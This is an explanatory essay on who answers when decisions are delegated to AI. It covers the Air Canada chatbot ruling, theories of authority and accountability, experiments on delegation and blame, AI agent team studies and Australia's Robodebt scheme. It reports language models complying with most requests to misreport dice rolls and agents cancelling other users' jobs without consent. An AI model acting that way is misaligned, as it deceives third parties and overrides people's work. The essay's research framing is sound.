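# Who decides to hand decisions to AI systems, and who answers for it

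## What it means to hand a decision to an AI system

Delegation means giving a task, and the authority or resources to carry it out, to another person or to a system. Governments, companies and private individuals now delegate to AI systems much of what officials and employees used to decide themselves, from how to rank job applicants to how to answer customers. Each arrangement involves two choices. First, a person or body (the decider) chooses to let the system produce a result, such as a score or an answer. Then the system produces it. People easily confuse the two choices, especially after something goes wrong, and ask why the system did what it did when it would be more useful to ask who decided to use it.

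A small Canadian case depended on this difference. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to look for a flight from Vancouver at the airline's reduced bereavement fare. The site's chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to another page on the site, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, bought a ticket each way and applied within the week. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading, but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

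Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. According to the tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers interpreted this as meaning that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called it a remarkable submission and rejected it, reasoning that a chatbot is part of a company's website and that the company is responsible for everything on the site. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

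Rivers decided the case without knowing how the chatbot worked. Air Canada did not tell him what kind of program it was, and it may have been quite a simple one. He focused on the company that had offered it to customers. Business Law Today notes that the ruling carries limited weight as precedent because it came from a tribunal, not a court. In *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot*, the lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) treats the ruling as an incremental step from older law on pre-programmed tools. Rivers did not have to decide whether a company can disclaim responsibility for its chatbot by contract, because Air Canada claimed that the terms of its tariff protected it but never filed those terms.

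### Formal and real authority

The tribunal could treat Air Canada as a single decider. But inside an organisation, one person often has the right to decide while another person's judgement settles the matter. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, by the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), calls the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority". It uses information to explain how the two separate.

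In their model a principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate) face several possible projects that look alike until somebody studies them. At least one would be very bad for the principal. She studies them and learns what each is worth with probability *E*; the agent does the same with probability *e*. If she is informed, she picks the project she likes best, worth *B* to her. If she is uninformed and the agent is informed, she accepts his proposal, because a blind pick of her own might be much worse. His favourite is worth on average α*B* to her, where α, a number above 0 and up to 1, measures how closely their interests match. Her expected gain is therefore

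*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*),

where *g*(*E*) is what her own attention costs her.

The subordinate can also be software. Suppose a manager must choose one of forty bids every week. A system ranks the bids, and she signs for the top-ranked one unless she has studied the bids herself. She studies them one week in ten, so *E* is 0.1. The system produces a usable ranking nine weeks in ten, so *e* is 0.9. Over a hundred weeks she signs 91 contracts, ten on her own judgement and 81 on the system's ranking. In the other nine weeks she hasn't studied the bids and the system produces no usable ranking, so no bid goes through.

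The formula also implies that the manager has less reason to check the system as it improves. Extra attention is worth (1 − *e*α)*B* to her. With *e* at 0.9 and α at 0.7, that is 0.37*B*, which may well justify a morning's reading. If *e* rises to 0.99 and α to 0.95, it is only about 0.06*B*, and she has good reason to stop reading. Aghion and Tirole add that overload and urgency also weaken a superior's control. A human in the loop, meaning a person who must review or approve a system's output before it takes effect, therefore has formal authority by design but real authority only when there is time and reason to look. In practice, human reviewers often fail to catch a system's errors.

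The analogy with software is imperfect. Aghion and Tirole's subordinate shows less initiative if he expects his boss to overrule him, so she can gain by not intervening. Overruling software has no such effect. Unlike the subordinate, a ranking system also has no favourite project of its own. If its first choice differs from what the manager would have wanted, the cause is the scoring rule or the data. A supplier or another department probably chose those, and so gained some of the real authority the manager lost.

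### A test for accountability

Authority concerns who chooses, which is separate from who answers afterwards. The usual word for answering afterwards, accountability, has become so popular that it can mean almost any form of good government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the public administration scholar Bovens (2007) defines it narrowly enough to check against facts, as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can question and judge the actor, and the actor may face good or bad consequences. This definition can be divided into four questions.

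| Question | What the definition requires | Moffatt's case |
|---|---|---|
| Who must answer? | A person or an organisation with an obligation, formal or informal, to explain itself | Air Canada, as a company |
| To whom? | A particular forum that can ask questions and pass judgement, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a professional body | The Civil Resolution Tribunal |
| About what? | The actor's conduct, for instance its legality, its procedure or its use of money | The care Air Canada took over the chatbot's accuracy |
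| With what consequences? | A real possibility of sanctions or rewards, even if none follows | An order to pay C$812.02, enforceable through the provincial court |

Scholars disagree about the last row. Some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who also require possible consequences, because without them an organisation is only volunteering information. His threshold is fairly low, and a fine, a call for a minister's resignation or the ordeal of explaining oneself on television would each meet it. The forum doesn't have to impose the consequence itself. An ombudsman, for example, usually cannot, but can report to a parliament that will put pressure on the minister.

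Transparency and public participation are often treated as accountability, but neither meets Bovens's definition. Publishing a system's code or error rates helps a forum but does not supply one. Consulting the public before adopting a system gives people influence over the choice, whereas accountability in Bovens's sense looks back at what an actor has done. A government that consults widely about an AI system may still answer to nobody for the results, and a court could later hold it to account even if it consulted nobody.

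Bovens wrote about European officials and agencies, not software, but his definition explains why the airline's position was odd. A chatbot can generate text that looks like an explanation, but it has no duty to give one and no money or job to lose if the explanation is bad. If the tribunal had accepted the chatbot as the responsible party, Moffatt would have had nobody to collect from.

### The responsibility gap and the people who deploy

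*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) makes a serious philosophical argument on the other side without treating the machine as a person. It starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which means they must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely among alternatives. This principle works well enough for ordinary machines. A manufacturer's operating manual sets out how a device will behave and so hands control to the user. If someone burns down a house while using a candle in the normal way, the user is responsible, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

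Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory disrupt this division. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to traffic in the building by trial and error, as some lifts already did when he was writing. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs the company a lot of money. The manufacturer can argue that the lift had changed its own settings since installation, so nobody at the factory could have predicted or prevented the delay. The people in the building did not control it either. Such machines learn partly by making errors like this, so better engineering will not remove them all. Matthias concludes that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to be justly held responsible. He calls this the responsibility gap, and he thinks giving up such machines is unrealistic.

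Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling lifts of this type without proper warning, but he treats this as a separate issue. The main reply to his argument rests on it. The building's owner could not foresee what the lift would do on a given morning, but did know it would experiment, and could have bought a conventional lift or set a maximum waiting time. The choice to install it therefore meets Matthias's own conditions of knowledge, freedom and alternatives. Negligence law already works this way. Rivers asked whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care, not whether it could have foreseen the sentence that misled Moffatt.

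The reply narrows the gap but doesn't quite close it. A hospital might test a diagnostic system thoroughly, warn patients about its error rate and keep a doctor on call, and the system could still harm someone. The hospital would have taken a reasonable risk, so a negligence claim would probably fail. Matthias observes that societies already spread the cost of blameless accidents through insurance and taxes, which compensates the victim but leaves nobody to blame. He also suspects that a "safe" alternative may sometimes not exist, which would make the choice to deploy less free than the reply assumes.

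### Many hands, and the wrong pair of hands

The reply also assumes that we can find whoever made the choice. That may be hard in a large organisation, and AI has made it harder. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, had already called this the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a policy, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any of them responsible. Thompson thinks that blaming the person at the top, or everyone together, distorts what responsibility means. He would instead ask what each official caused and willed. A procurement officer might dispute having caused the outcome by saying the purchase would have gone ahead anyway, or dispute having willed it by saying nobody mentioned the error rate.

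Time adds to the trouble. Officials often move on before anyone can tell that an idea of theirs has failed, and Bovens writes of organisations run on "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". He describes four ways for a forum to cope:

- It can hold the organisation itself to account, as courts tend to do and as Rivers did.
- It can call the person at the top, who may then deal with subordinates internally. This is how ministers answer to parliaments.
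- It can hold any member responsible for the whole, which Bovens finds hard to justify except in small collegiate bodies such as cabinets.
- It can judge each individual by his or her own contribution. Bovens considers this the most adequate morally, and it plainly needs the most evidence.

Holding the organisation to account gets the victim paid, but it need not reveal who inside approved the system or whether anyone objected. The Moffatt ruling, for example, does not name anyone at Air Canada who chose to install the chatbot. Identifying the people involved takes even longer when the organisation bought its AI system, because some of them work for other organisations. The developer that built a system is often a different company from the deployer that uses it.

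A forum in a hurry may blame whoever was closest to the event. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage that followed. She uses "moral crumple zone" to describe how responsibility is wrongly attributed to a person who had limited control over the system's behaviour. The term comes from the part of a car that crushes in a collision to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains in a notice for a session with Elish that a moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

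The manager with the forty bids could end up in that role. If the system's first choice turns out to be a fraud, the file will contain her signature and very little about the scoring rule. She is partly responsible because she signed what she had not read. How responsible she is depends on whether her employer gave her time to read it and whether she could have refused to sign without penalty. Someone also chose those arrangements, and investigators who look only at who signed will miss that.

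### One or many people, one or many systems

The examples so far involve one organisation using one system. Critch and Krueger, in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), classify cases by the number of humans and the number of AI systems, with the number of humans first in each label. Their subject is the risk of human extinction, but their grid applies to ordinary cases too. Throughout, they describe the relation between people and AI systems as delegation, partly to keep attention on people's accountability for the systems they give tasks to. In the table below, an AI agent is a system that carries out a task over several steps using tools, accounts or money that someone has given it.

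| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **One human stakeholder** | Single/single: an airline with a chatbot on its site | Single/multi: one person directing several AI agents |
| **Several human stakeholders** | Multi/single: an office assistant serving staff who want different things | Multi/multi: competing firms, each with its own trading algorithm |

A "single stakeholder" can be an institution if its members agree well enough to act as one. According to the paper, it is an open research question when this condition holds, partly because many people have a hand in what an institution does. In the top-left cell, success depends on three human abilities: understanding what the system will do, telling it what to do, and stopping or repairing it when the other two fail. When there are several stakeholders, they may also disagree about what to tell the system or when to stop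 it.

Critch and Krueger expect cases to move out of the top-left cell. Once a powerful system works for one owner, outsiders will want some control over it, and its creators may come into conflict over its use. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and rival groups will try to reproduce it. People disagree about whether ordinary diplomacy and law can manage the result. One reason for optimism is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against ozone-destroying chemicals, which states signed in 1987, 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. The stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 is a reason for pessimism, because competing firms' trading algorithms interacted in a way none of the firms had planned. Critch and Krueger do not predict which example will prove the better guide, but they recommend technical work on the many-to-many case before the world needs it.

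The crash returns as a leading example in Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, which sorts large-scale harms from AI by who was behind them and what those people expected or meant. The sorting proceeds by yes-or-no questions, so every harm to society at large lands in one of six types:

- Diffusion of responsibility, where no unified group is primarily accountable for the technology.
- "Bigger than expected", where a unified group built something without expecting it to affect society much.
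- "Worse than expected", where they expected a large effect and thought it would be safe.
- Willful indifference, where they foresaw substantial harm as a side effect and went ahead.
- Criminal weaponization, where people who do not act for a state meant to do harm.
- State weaponization, where those who meant harm were acting for a state.

The remedy depends on the type of risk. For indifferent companies, Critch and Russell want enforceable industry standards and outside audits. For surprises, they want professional norms and systems that can predict the size of their own effects. Diffusion of responsibility is harder to remedy, because there may be nobody to audit. In the flash crash, many companies' algorithms together cut US share values by more than a trillion dollars within minutes, though people were able to reverse the damage. Each company could have answered for its choice to use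 its own algorithm, but none had chosen the crash. Rivals may also push one another into delegating more than any of them would alone. In one of Critch and Russell's fictional scenarios, firms that keep human managers lose out to firms that automate, until nearly every surviving company runs without people.

The taxonomy is weak on deployment because most of its branches are questions about a technology's creators. One well-organised developer may sell a carefully tested product to ten thousand deployers, some careful and some reckless. The developer's intentions then do little to establish who should answer for a particular use. The same questions work better when asked separately of the developer and each deployer.

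### Chains of agents

AI agents can also delegate, by splitting up a large task and passing parts to other agents, which may do the same. For example, agent A may give a task to B, and B may give part of it to C. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper from February 2026, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero propose rules for such chains.

When A delegates a task to B and B delegates part of it to C, B should pass on only the permissions C needs for its part, so that a fault or break-in at C does not expose everything A controls. B is accountable to A for C's work. A has no contract with C and often cannot monitor it, so B must check that work and send A a signed report of the result. If C fails and A suffers a loss, A claims against B, which cannot excuse itself by blaming C, and B claims against C in turn.

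This becomes fragile when the chain has many links. Tomašev and colleagues warn of an accountability vacuum in which the person who gave the original instruction cannot reasonably check what the last agent did. They propose a "liability firebreak", a fixed point at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for fresh authority. They acknowledge that asking brings back the problem of the manager and her signature, because people who receive too many requests start approving them out of habit. They suggest letting routine steps through and requiring real attention only where the stakes or the uncertainty are high.

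Accepting liability is the stranger half of the proposal, because an agent has no assets of its own to pay with. The paper would have agents post a financial stake before starting work, but a person or company has to supply that money. If B is a booking agent run by a travel company, A's owner has a claim against the travel company, much as Moffatt had one against Air Canada.

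## Experiments on people who delegate to machines

Handing over a task can change what people are willing to have done on their behalf. Economists and psychologists study this with small games for money, in which they vary who or what carries out the task and keep the rest the same. The main evidence on cheating comes from the 13 experiments in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025).

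### Cheating at dice through a program

Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point they reported, whatever the die had shown. The true rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents, and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways.

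| Who reported | What the participant chose | Share of participants who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Each of the ten reports | 95% |
| A program following explicit rules | The number to report for each face of the die | About 75% |
| A program trained on example data | One of three sets of past reports: honest, sometimes inflated, or always six | About 50% |
| A program with a general goal | A point on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

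In a second experiment, with 801 people, participants could refuse to delegate. About half of those offered a program used it, whichever method they had, and those who used it were honest at almost the same rates as in the first experiment.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's reluctance to see themselves as liars, which leads many to pass up a profitable lie. To cheat, someone who writes rules for the program has to enter something like "if the die shows 1, report 6", which is hard to see as anything but a lie. Participants who turn the dial towards profit can collect the extra cents from the program's false reports without having asked it to lie.

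For the 15% figure, the researchers counted a participant as honest only if the dial pointed all the way to accuracy. Someone who moved it one notch away counted as a partial cheat, perhaps without much idea of what that notch would do. The main results held when the researchers used the reported numbers instead of these categories, so the order of the methods is more reliable than the exact percentage. Köbis and colleagues had not expected the first drop in the table, from 95% to 75%, and vagueness can't explain it because the rules were explicit.

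Most people now instruct AI systems in ordinary language, which lets them hint at what they want. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes one participant who told the AI to do what it thought was right but added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". In a third experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for a human delegate and for a chatbot. The writers said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for cheating, and the share was no higher for the chatbot than for the person. Outside raters who read the same instructions put the share at 40%, and almost all of the difference was in requests for partial cheating. Some writers may have hinted at more cheating than they later admitted.

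Compliance differed far more between human and AI delegates than the requests did. The researchers recruited 975 people to carry out the instructions and paid them for matching what the writer wanted. When the writer wanted ten sixes, about half refused, although refusing cost them money. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of such requests, and Meta's Llama 3.3 with 79%. In a version about tax, participants declared income on which they owed 35% to the Red Cross, and the four models complied with about 60% of requests to declare nothing. Across the two games, human delegates complied with 25% to 40% of requests to cheat fully.

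Reminders about honesty reduced the models' compliance, but in the dice game only a flat ban on misreporting die rolls, added at the end of the user's instruction, made most answers honest for all four models. A user who planned to cheat would not add that ban. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their compliance rates are out of date. The human refusals matter more for this subject. An employer who replaces staff with software may lose people who would have refused, and probably won't notice, since nobody records the requests an employer never made because they expected staff to refuse.

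In a supplementary experiment, participants chose a human or machine delegate based on its past reports instead of giving it instructions. They preferred dishonest delegates of both kinds, and chose fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest people.

### Who takes the blame

People may also delegate because someone else will then take the blame. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested this with students in Zurich, using only human delegates at first. Four players shared 20 points. The first player could choose a fair split of five points each, or an unfair one that gave the first and second players nine each and the two receivers one each. The first player could also leave the choice to the second, who stood to gain just as much from the unfair split. One receiver could then spend a point to take up to seven points from the others.

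When the first player chose the unfair split directly, receivers took away an average of 4.27 points. When the first player delegated and the second chose the unfair split, receivers took only 1.31 points from the first player and 3.96 from the second. First players seem to have foreseen this, since 56% delegated when receivers could punish, compared with only 17% in a version without punishment. Those who delegated also earned the most, averaging 5.93 points after punishment, compared with 4.80 for choosing fairly and 4.73 for choosing unfairly.

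Bartling and Fischbacher propose a measure of responsibility that predicts punishment better than the outcome or the players' intentions do. It asks how much each player's move raised the probability of the unfair split. If that probability is *p*₀ before anyone moves and *p*₁ after the first player delegates, and the second player then chooses the unfair split, the shares of responsibility are

first player: (*p*₁ − *p*₀)/(1 − *p*₀); second player: (1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀).

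In the experiment, about 39% of groups ended up with the unfair split, and 40% of second players chose it when they had the choice. If receivers had expected these rates, the first player's share would be about 2%. Instead, receivers aimed about a quarter of the punishment at the first player. Bartling and Fischbacher point out that the first player could have secured the fair split but did not. The reply to Matthias's responsibility gap is the same point applied to people who choose to install a machine.

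In another version, the first player could delegate only to a computerised die with a 40% chance of landing on the unfair split. Receivers took 4.64 points from a first player who chose the unfair split directly, but 2.98 from one whose die landed on it. Punishment was about a third lower with the die, even though no other person had made a choice.

An AI delegate appears to choose, as a person does, but nobody can take money from it, any more than from a die. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) let participants decide whether a third person's pay would depend on their own answers to a logic task or on a delegate's. Some could delegate to another participant and others to an algorithm. The algorithm made errors as often as the people in the room, so that a difference in skill could not affect the choice. Feier and colleagues found that people escaped punishment more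 easily by delegating to the algorithm than by delegating to a person.

Later studies do not agree on the direction:

- In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), observers of a bad moral outcome held a human more responsible when the human's teammate was an AI than when it was another person.
- *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) reports that observers shifted slightly less responsibility to an AI adviser than to a human one. The gap was about two points (35.7 against 37.8), and the punishments they paid for did not follow it.
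- *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) added a careless developer to a story about an AI system that caused harm. Readers then judged the human user less harshly, while their view of the AI hardly changed.

Driving studies have also had mixed results. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reports that in one study people blamed an automated driver less than a human driver when both had erred, while in another they blamed the automated driver more in every situation tested.

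Part of the disagreement may come from differences in the human's role. Feier's delegators had handed over the whole task, whereas the human in a mixed team is still working when things go wrong and is the only member who can answer for it. That position is close to Elish's moral crumple zone. Given the developer result, a company that uses an AI system may gain from drawing attention to its supplier.

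People seem to find it convenient to delegate moral decisions to machines. Hüholt (2026) found significantly more demand to delegate a moral decision to an AI than to a human. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, participants divided $10 between themselves and a stranger, and about 35% chose to involve ChatGPT even though this made the experiment much longer. They gave the stranger significantly less than the others did. But people who already meant to keep more may have been more likely to involve ChatGPT, so the difference may not be an effect of using it. Recipients may not mind the delegation itself. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, players treated a partner about equally well whether the partner had chosen to let a language model decide or the model had taken over at random.

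### When delegating helps a group

Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) found in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* that delegation made groups more cooperative. Their game imitates problems such as climate action, where a group must contribute now to avoid a likely loss later. Each of six players started with 40 units and gave 0, 2 or 4 of them to a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached 120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, there was a 90% chance that everyone lost it all.

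Eight of 12 groups in which people played for themselves reached the target. So did 13 of 15 groups in which each player picked a ready-made program to play instead, and seven of eight in which the players set the program's rules. Some programs gave the same amount every round, and others changed the amount depending on what the rest of the group had just given.

The numbers are small. Seven of these 35 groups failed, including four of the 12 human groups. If failures were spread at random across the groups, at least four would fall among the human groups about one time in six. Mixed groups of three people and three programs did no better than people alone, with 11 of 16 succeeding.

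Fernández Domingos and colleagues think the programs worked as a commitment. People playing live tend to give a little at first and then wait to see whether others give. A player who has chosen a program beforehand can't respond to a disappointing fourth round by giving nothing in the fifth.

This does not contradict the dice experiments, because the two games differ in two ways. Dice players who chose profit took the money from the researchers and risked nothing, while players who chose a stingy program in the group game risked their own savings. Players in the group game also had to choose a definite pattern of giving, which is closer to writing rules than to turning a dial. Comparing the two games can't show which difference matters more.

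But earnings were more unequal in the groups that used programs, and most participants said they would rather play for themselves next time. Köbis and colleagues found the same reluctance in 74% of the people who had written instructions for delegates. In the mixed groups that failed, 80% of the human players believed humans had contributed more than the programs, although the programs had contributed very slightly more.

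### When the delegates are a team

Two studies from autumn 2026 examined the AI delegates themselves, without human players. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, October 2026) compared a single AI agent serving several simulated users with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The study ran 77 scenarios, usually 20 times each, on up to five models. The users always competed for something scarce, and the agents in a team could message each other. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, in three of the four settings.

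| What the users shared | Measure of success | One shared agent | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overnight budget for running AI jobs | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Machines for testing code before a release | Value of the changes released, as a share of the best feasible plan | 92% | 81% |
| A fully booked clinic calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

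In the fourth setting (group food orders and travel bookings), the shared agent honoured one member's explicit request about twice as often as the teams did.

The teams failed for different reasons. With the shared budget, many agents never acted, and the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four to 16 agents. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models instead stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a team could get a good total even when one user's agent had cancelled another user's work. In the group orders, agents often completed the purchase before reading messages that other agents had already sent.

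The remedies varied accordingly. At the clinic, the researchers told every agent to insist on a same-day visit for urgent patients, to act on information from other callers and to book before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the shared agent, so separate agents don't always do worse. For the shared budget, teams of four and eight outperformed the shared agent when they had a lead agent told to put the most valuable jobs first. A lead agent barely helped with the group orders. Letting only one agent check out rescued 47% of failed Opus 5 runs, but rerunning them rescued 46%. Blocking the purchase until the agent had read its messages rescued 73%.

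All of these remedies need someone with authority over every user's agent. A clinic can set a booking rule for everyone who contacts it, but patients who each bring their own assistant cannot. Paliskara and colleagues warn that shared workspaces that develop without a plan may have no one with that authority.

Even agents with a common goal and a single client can neglect work that none of them is specifically responsible for. In November, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so a program had to catch at least 27 of them to meet the first target.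 Even with no false alarms, that would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, so no program could meet both targets. The researchers recorded the share of sepsis cases each program caught.

In some runs one agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent split it among eight coding agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' catch rate was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but five or less for the two weakest models.

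Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the loss to diffusion of responsibility, a machine counterpart to the problem of many hands. Agents in teams kept to their own part and tested the finished program less often than single agents did. When they saw it miss patients, they were also less likely to try to repair it. Averaged over five models, the single agent's advantage shrank from 24 points to 4 once the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed the harm and attempted a repair. The researchers had not assigned those behaviours at random, so the adjustment supports their explanation but doesn't prove it.

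They then tried several ways to close the gap. Group chat, mutual review and telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not work reliably. Naming one coder as safety lead, with the power to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by 26 points over the ordinary team. Adding a safety document written by the manager agent brought the gain to 32 points. A lead helped much less in a second task, a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation. There, a lead alone gained 1.5 points and a lead with a safety document gained 8.5, compared with 12.4 for a single agent. All the models came from Anthropic's Claude family.

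The study treats the single agent's balance between safety and cost as the right one. A hospital might want a different balance, and would normally make that choice itself. Anyone who sets two targets that cannot both be met implicitly leaves the choice to the software, much like the dice player who turned the dial towards profit.

### From games to institutions

Laboratory games make it easier to isolate causes. Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned people to the rules, the examples or the dial, so differences between the people in each group cannot explain why the dial produced more cheating. A government department changes its software, staff and targets together, which rules out such a clean comparison. The dice task also has some connection to behaviour outside the laboratory, since earlier researchers found that people who cheat at it are more likely to dodge fares on public transport.

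The percentages from these experiments do not apply outside them. Nobody in the dice game could gain more than 25 cents by lying or lose a job over it, and the person who set the dial also received the money. An official who adopts an AI system usually spends public funds, gains nothing directly and needs several colleagues to agree. The dice and tax games also gave participants no chance to collude, so we can learn little from them about pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high.

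The blame experiments simplify even more. Bartling and Fischbacher's receivers knew exactly who had chosen what, while a court or parliament has to find out, often years later and from people who are reluctant to tell. Observers' ratings are also a poor guide to legal outcomes. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, a study of AI-assisted legal decisions, separates perceived accountability from formal liability for this reason. Air Canada, for example, had to pay Moffatt whether or not the public would have blamed the chatbot.

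Institutions also keep records, which might discourage some of the cheating. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. An auditor can ask to see a saved instruction or a dial setting, but participants in the dice game did not expect an audit.

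## How Australian officials automated welfare debts in the Robodebt scheme

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt programme used a computer to calculate supposed overpayments of welfare benefits and demand the money back. The computer applied a simple rule that a clerk could have applied with a calculator, and involved no machine learning. Even so, Robodebt is one of the best-documented cases of officials handing decisions to a machine, because a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel documents and testimony, later established who had chosen the rule and who had doubted it.

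### How income averaging created debts

Australia calculates unemployment and similar benefits by the fortnight. Recipients report what they earned in each fortnight, and higher earnings reduce the payment. The Tax Office held only a yearly total of earnings from each job. Robodebt divided that total by the 26 fortnights in a year and used the result as the person's income for each fortnight. If this average was higher than the recipient had reported, the system treated the recipient as having under-reported.

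Suppose a man earns A$26,000 between July and December, the first half of the Australian tax year, and then loses his job. He earns nothing from January to June, reports this truthfully, and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. To keep the sums simple, suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar he earns above A$100 in a fortnight.

| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
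| Earnings per fortnight, July to December | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| Earnings per fortnight, January to June | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Correct benefit per fortnight, January to June | A$500 | A$50 |
| Overpayment over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

Averaging has moved half of his wages from the months when he worked into the months when he earned nothing. He claimed no benefit while he was working, so the lower income assigned to those months doesn't offset the false debt. The method gives the right answer for someone with the same wage all year. Peter Whiteford, a social policy scholar who advised the Royal Commission, explained on Austaxpolicy that steady earnings are unlikely among people without standard full-time jobs. Averaging is a particular problem for students, because their academic year doesn't coincide with the tax year.

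Officials had used averaging for more than 30 years, but as a last resort. An experienced compliance officer would first ask employers and the recipient for the fortnightly figures. Robodebt made averaging the default and left the recipient to get the figures and show online that the average was wrong. If the recipient didn't respond or couldn't find the evidence, the department applied the average and demanded repayment. Some demands went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so people needed payslips that were several years old, perhaps from an employer that no longer existed. The department had legal power to get the same information from employers.

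### From a compliance branch to cabinet

The idea came from middle management in early 2014, when Jason Ryman, a director in the compliance branch of the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, asked his team for ways to modernise its checks. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, traces its main features to a discussion paper of March 2014. The department would show recipients the Tax Office data and apply it to their records if they did nothing. In June Ryman wrote that legislation was "not a barrier", although departmental policy would have to change.

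The branch held 866,857 unexamined cases from three tax years in which Tax Office data did not match what people had reported. It had staff to review about 30,000 a year, so clearing them by hand would have taken nearly 29 years. Officials estimated that an automated process would save A$1.2 billion. When they tested averaging on these records, it increased the debts by about 13%, so the branch knew before cabinet saw the proposal that averaging changed what people appeared to owe.

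A second department, Social Services, was responsible for welfare policy and law. Two of its officials later told investigators that when Human Services presented the proposal in October 2014, they had thought it laughable, or so bad that it made them want to swear. Neither told Human Services, but they did ask colleagues for advice. On 7 November David Mason, a policy official, replied that averaging "does not accord with legislation", which assessed earnings by the fortnight. He could not see how the department would defend the debts in a tribunal or court. The formal legal advice, a single sentence by the lawyer Simon Jordan, followed on 18 December. He wrote more cautiously that a debt based on averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Nobody passed these conclusions on to Human Services before Christmas.

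Scott Morrison became Minister for Social Services on 23 December 2014. A week later he asked Kathryn Campbell, head of Human Services, for ways to protect the integrity of welfare spending, and her officials included the averaging proposal in their reply. On 16 January 2015 Andrew Whitecross, a Social Services manager, warned his deputy secretary, Serena Wilson, that the law would not support debts calculated by averaging. She replied that she had been concerned too. In February Morrison received a version of the proposal that still mentioned a need for legislative change, and on 20 February he authorised the departments to develop it further.

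Mark Withnell, the general manager for business integrity at Human Services, then told two Social Services officials that the revised scheme would not involve averaging, although he knew that it would. According to Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout*, he told them that staff would investigate mainly by hand and average only as a last resort. That could not have worked, because almost 867,000 cases were planned and staff could manually investigate fewer than 30,000 a year. The proposal that went to cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee mentioned neither averaging nor the legal advice, and the committee approved it on 25 March.

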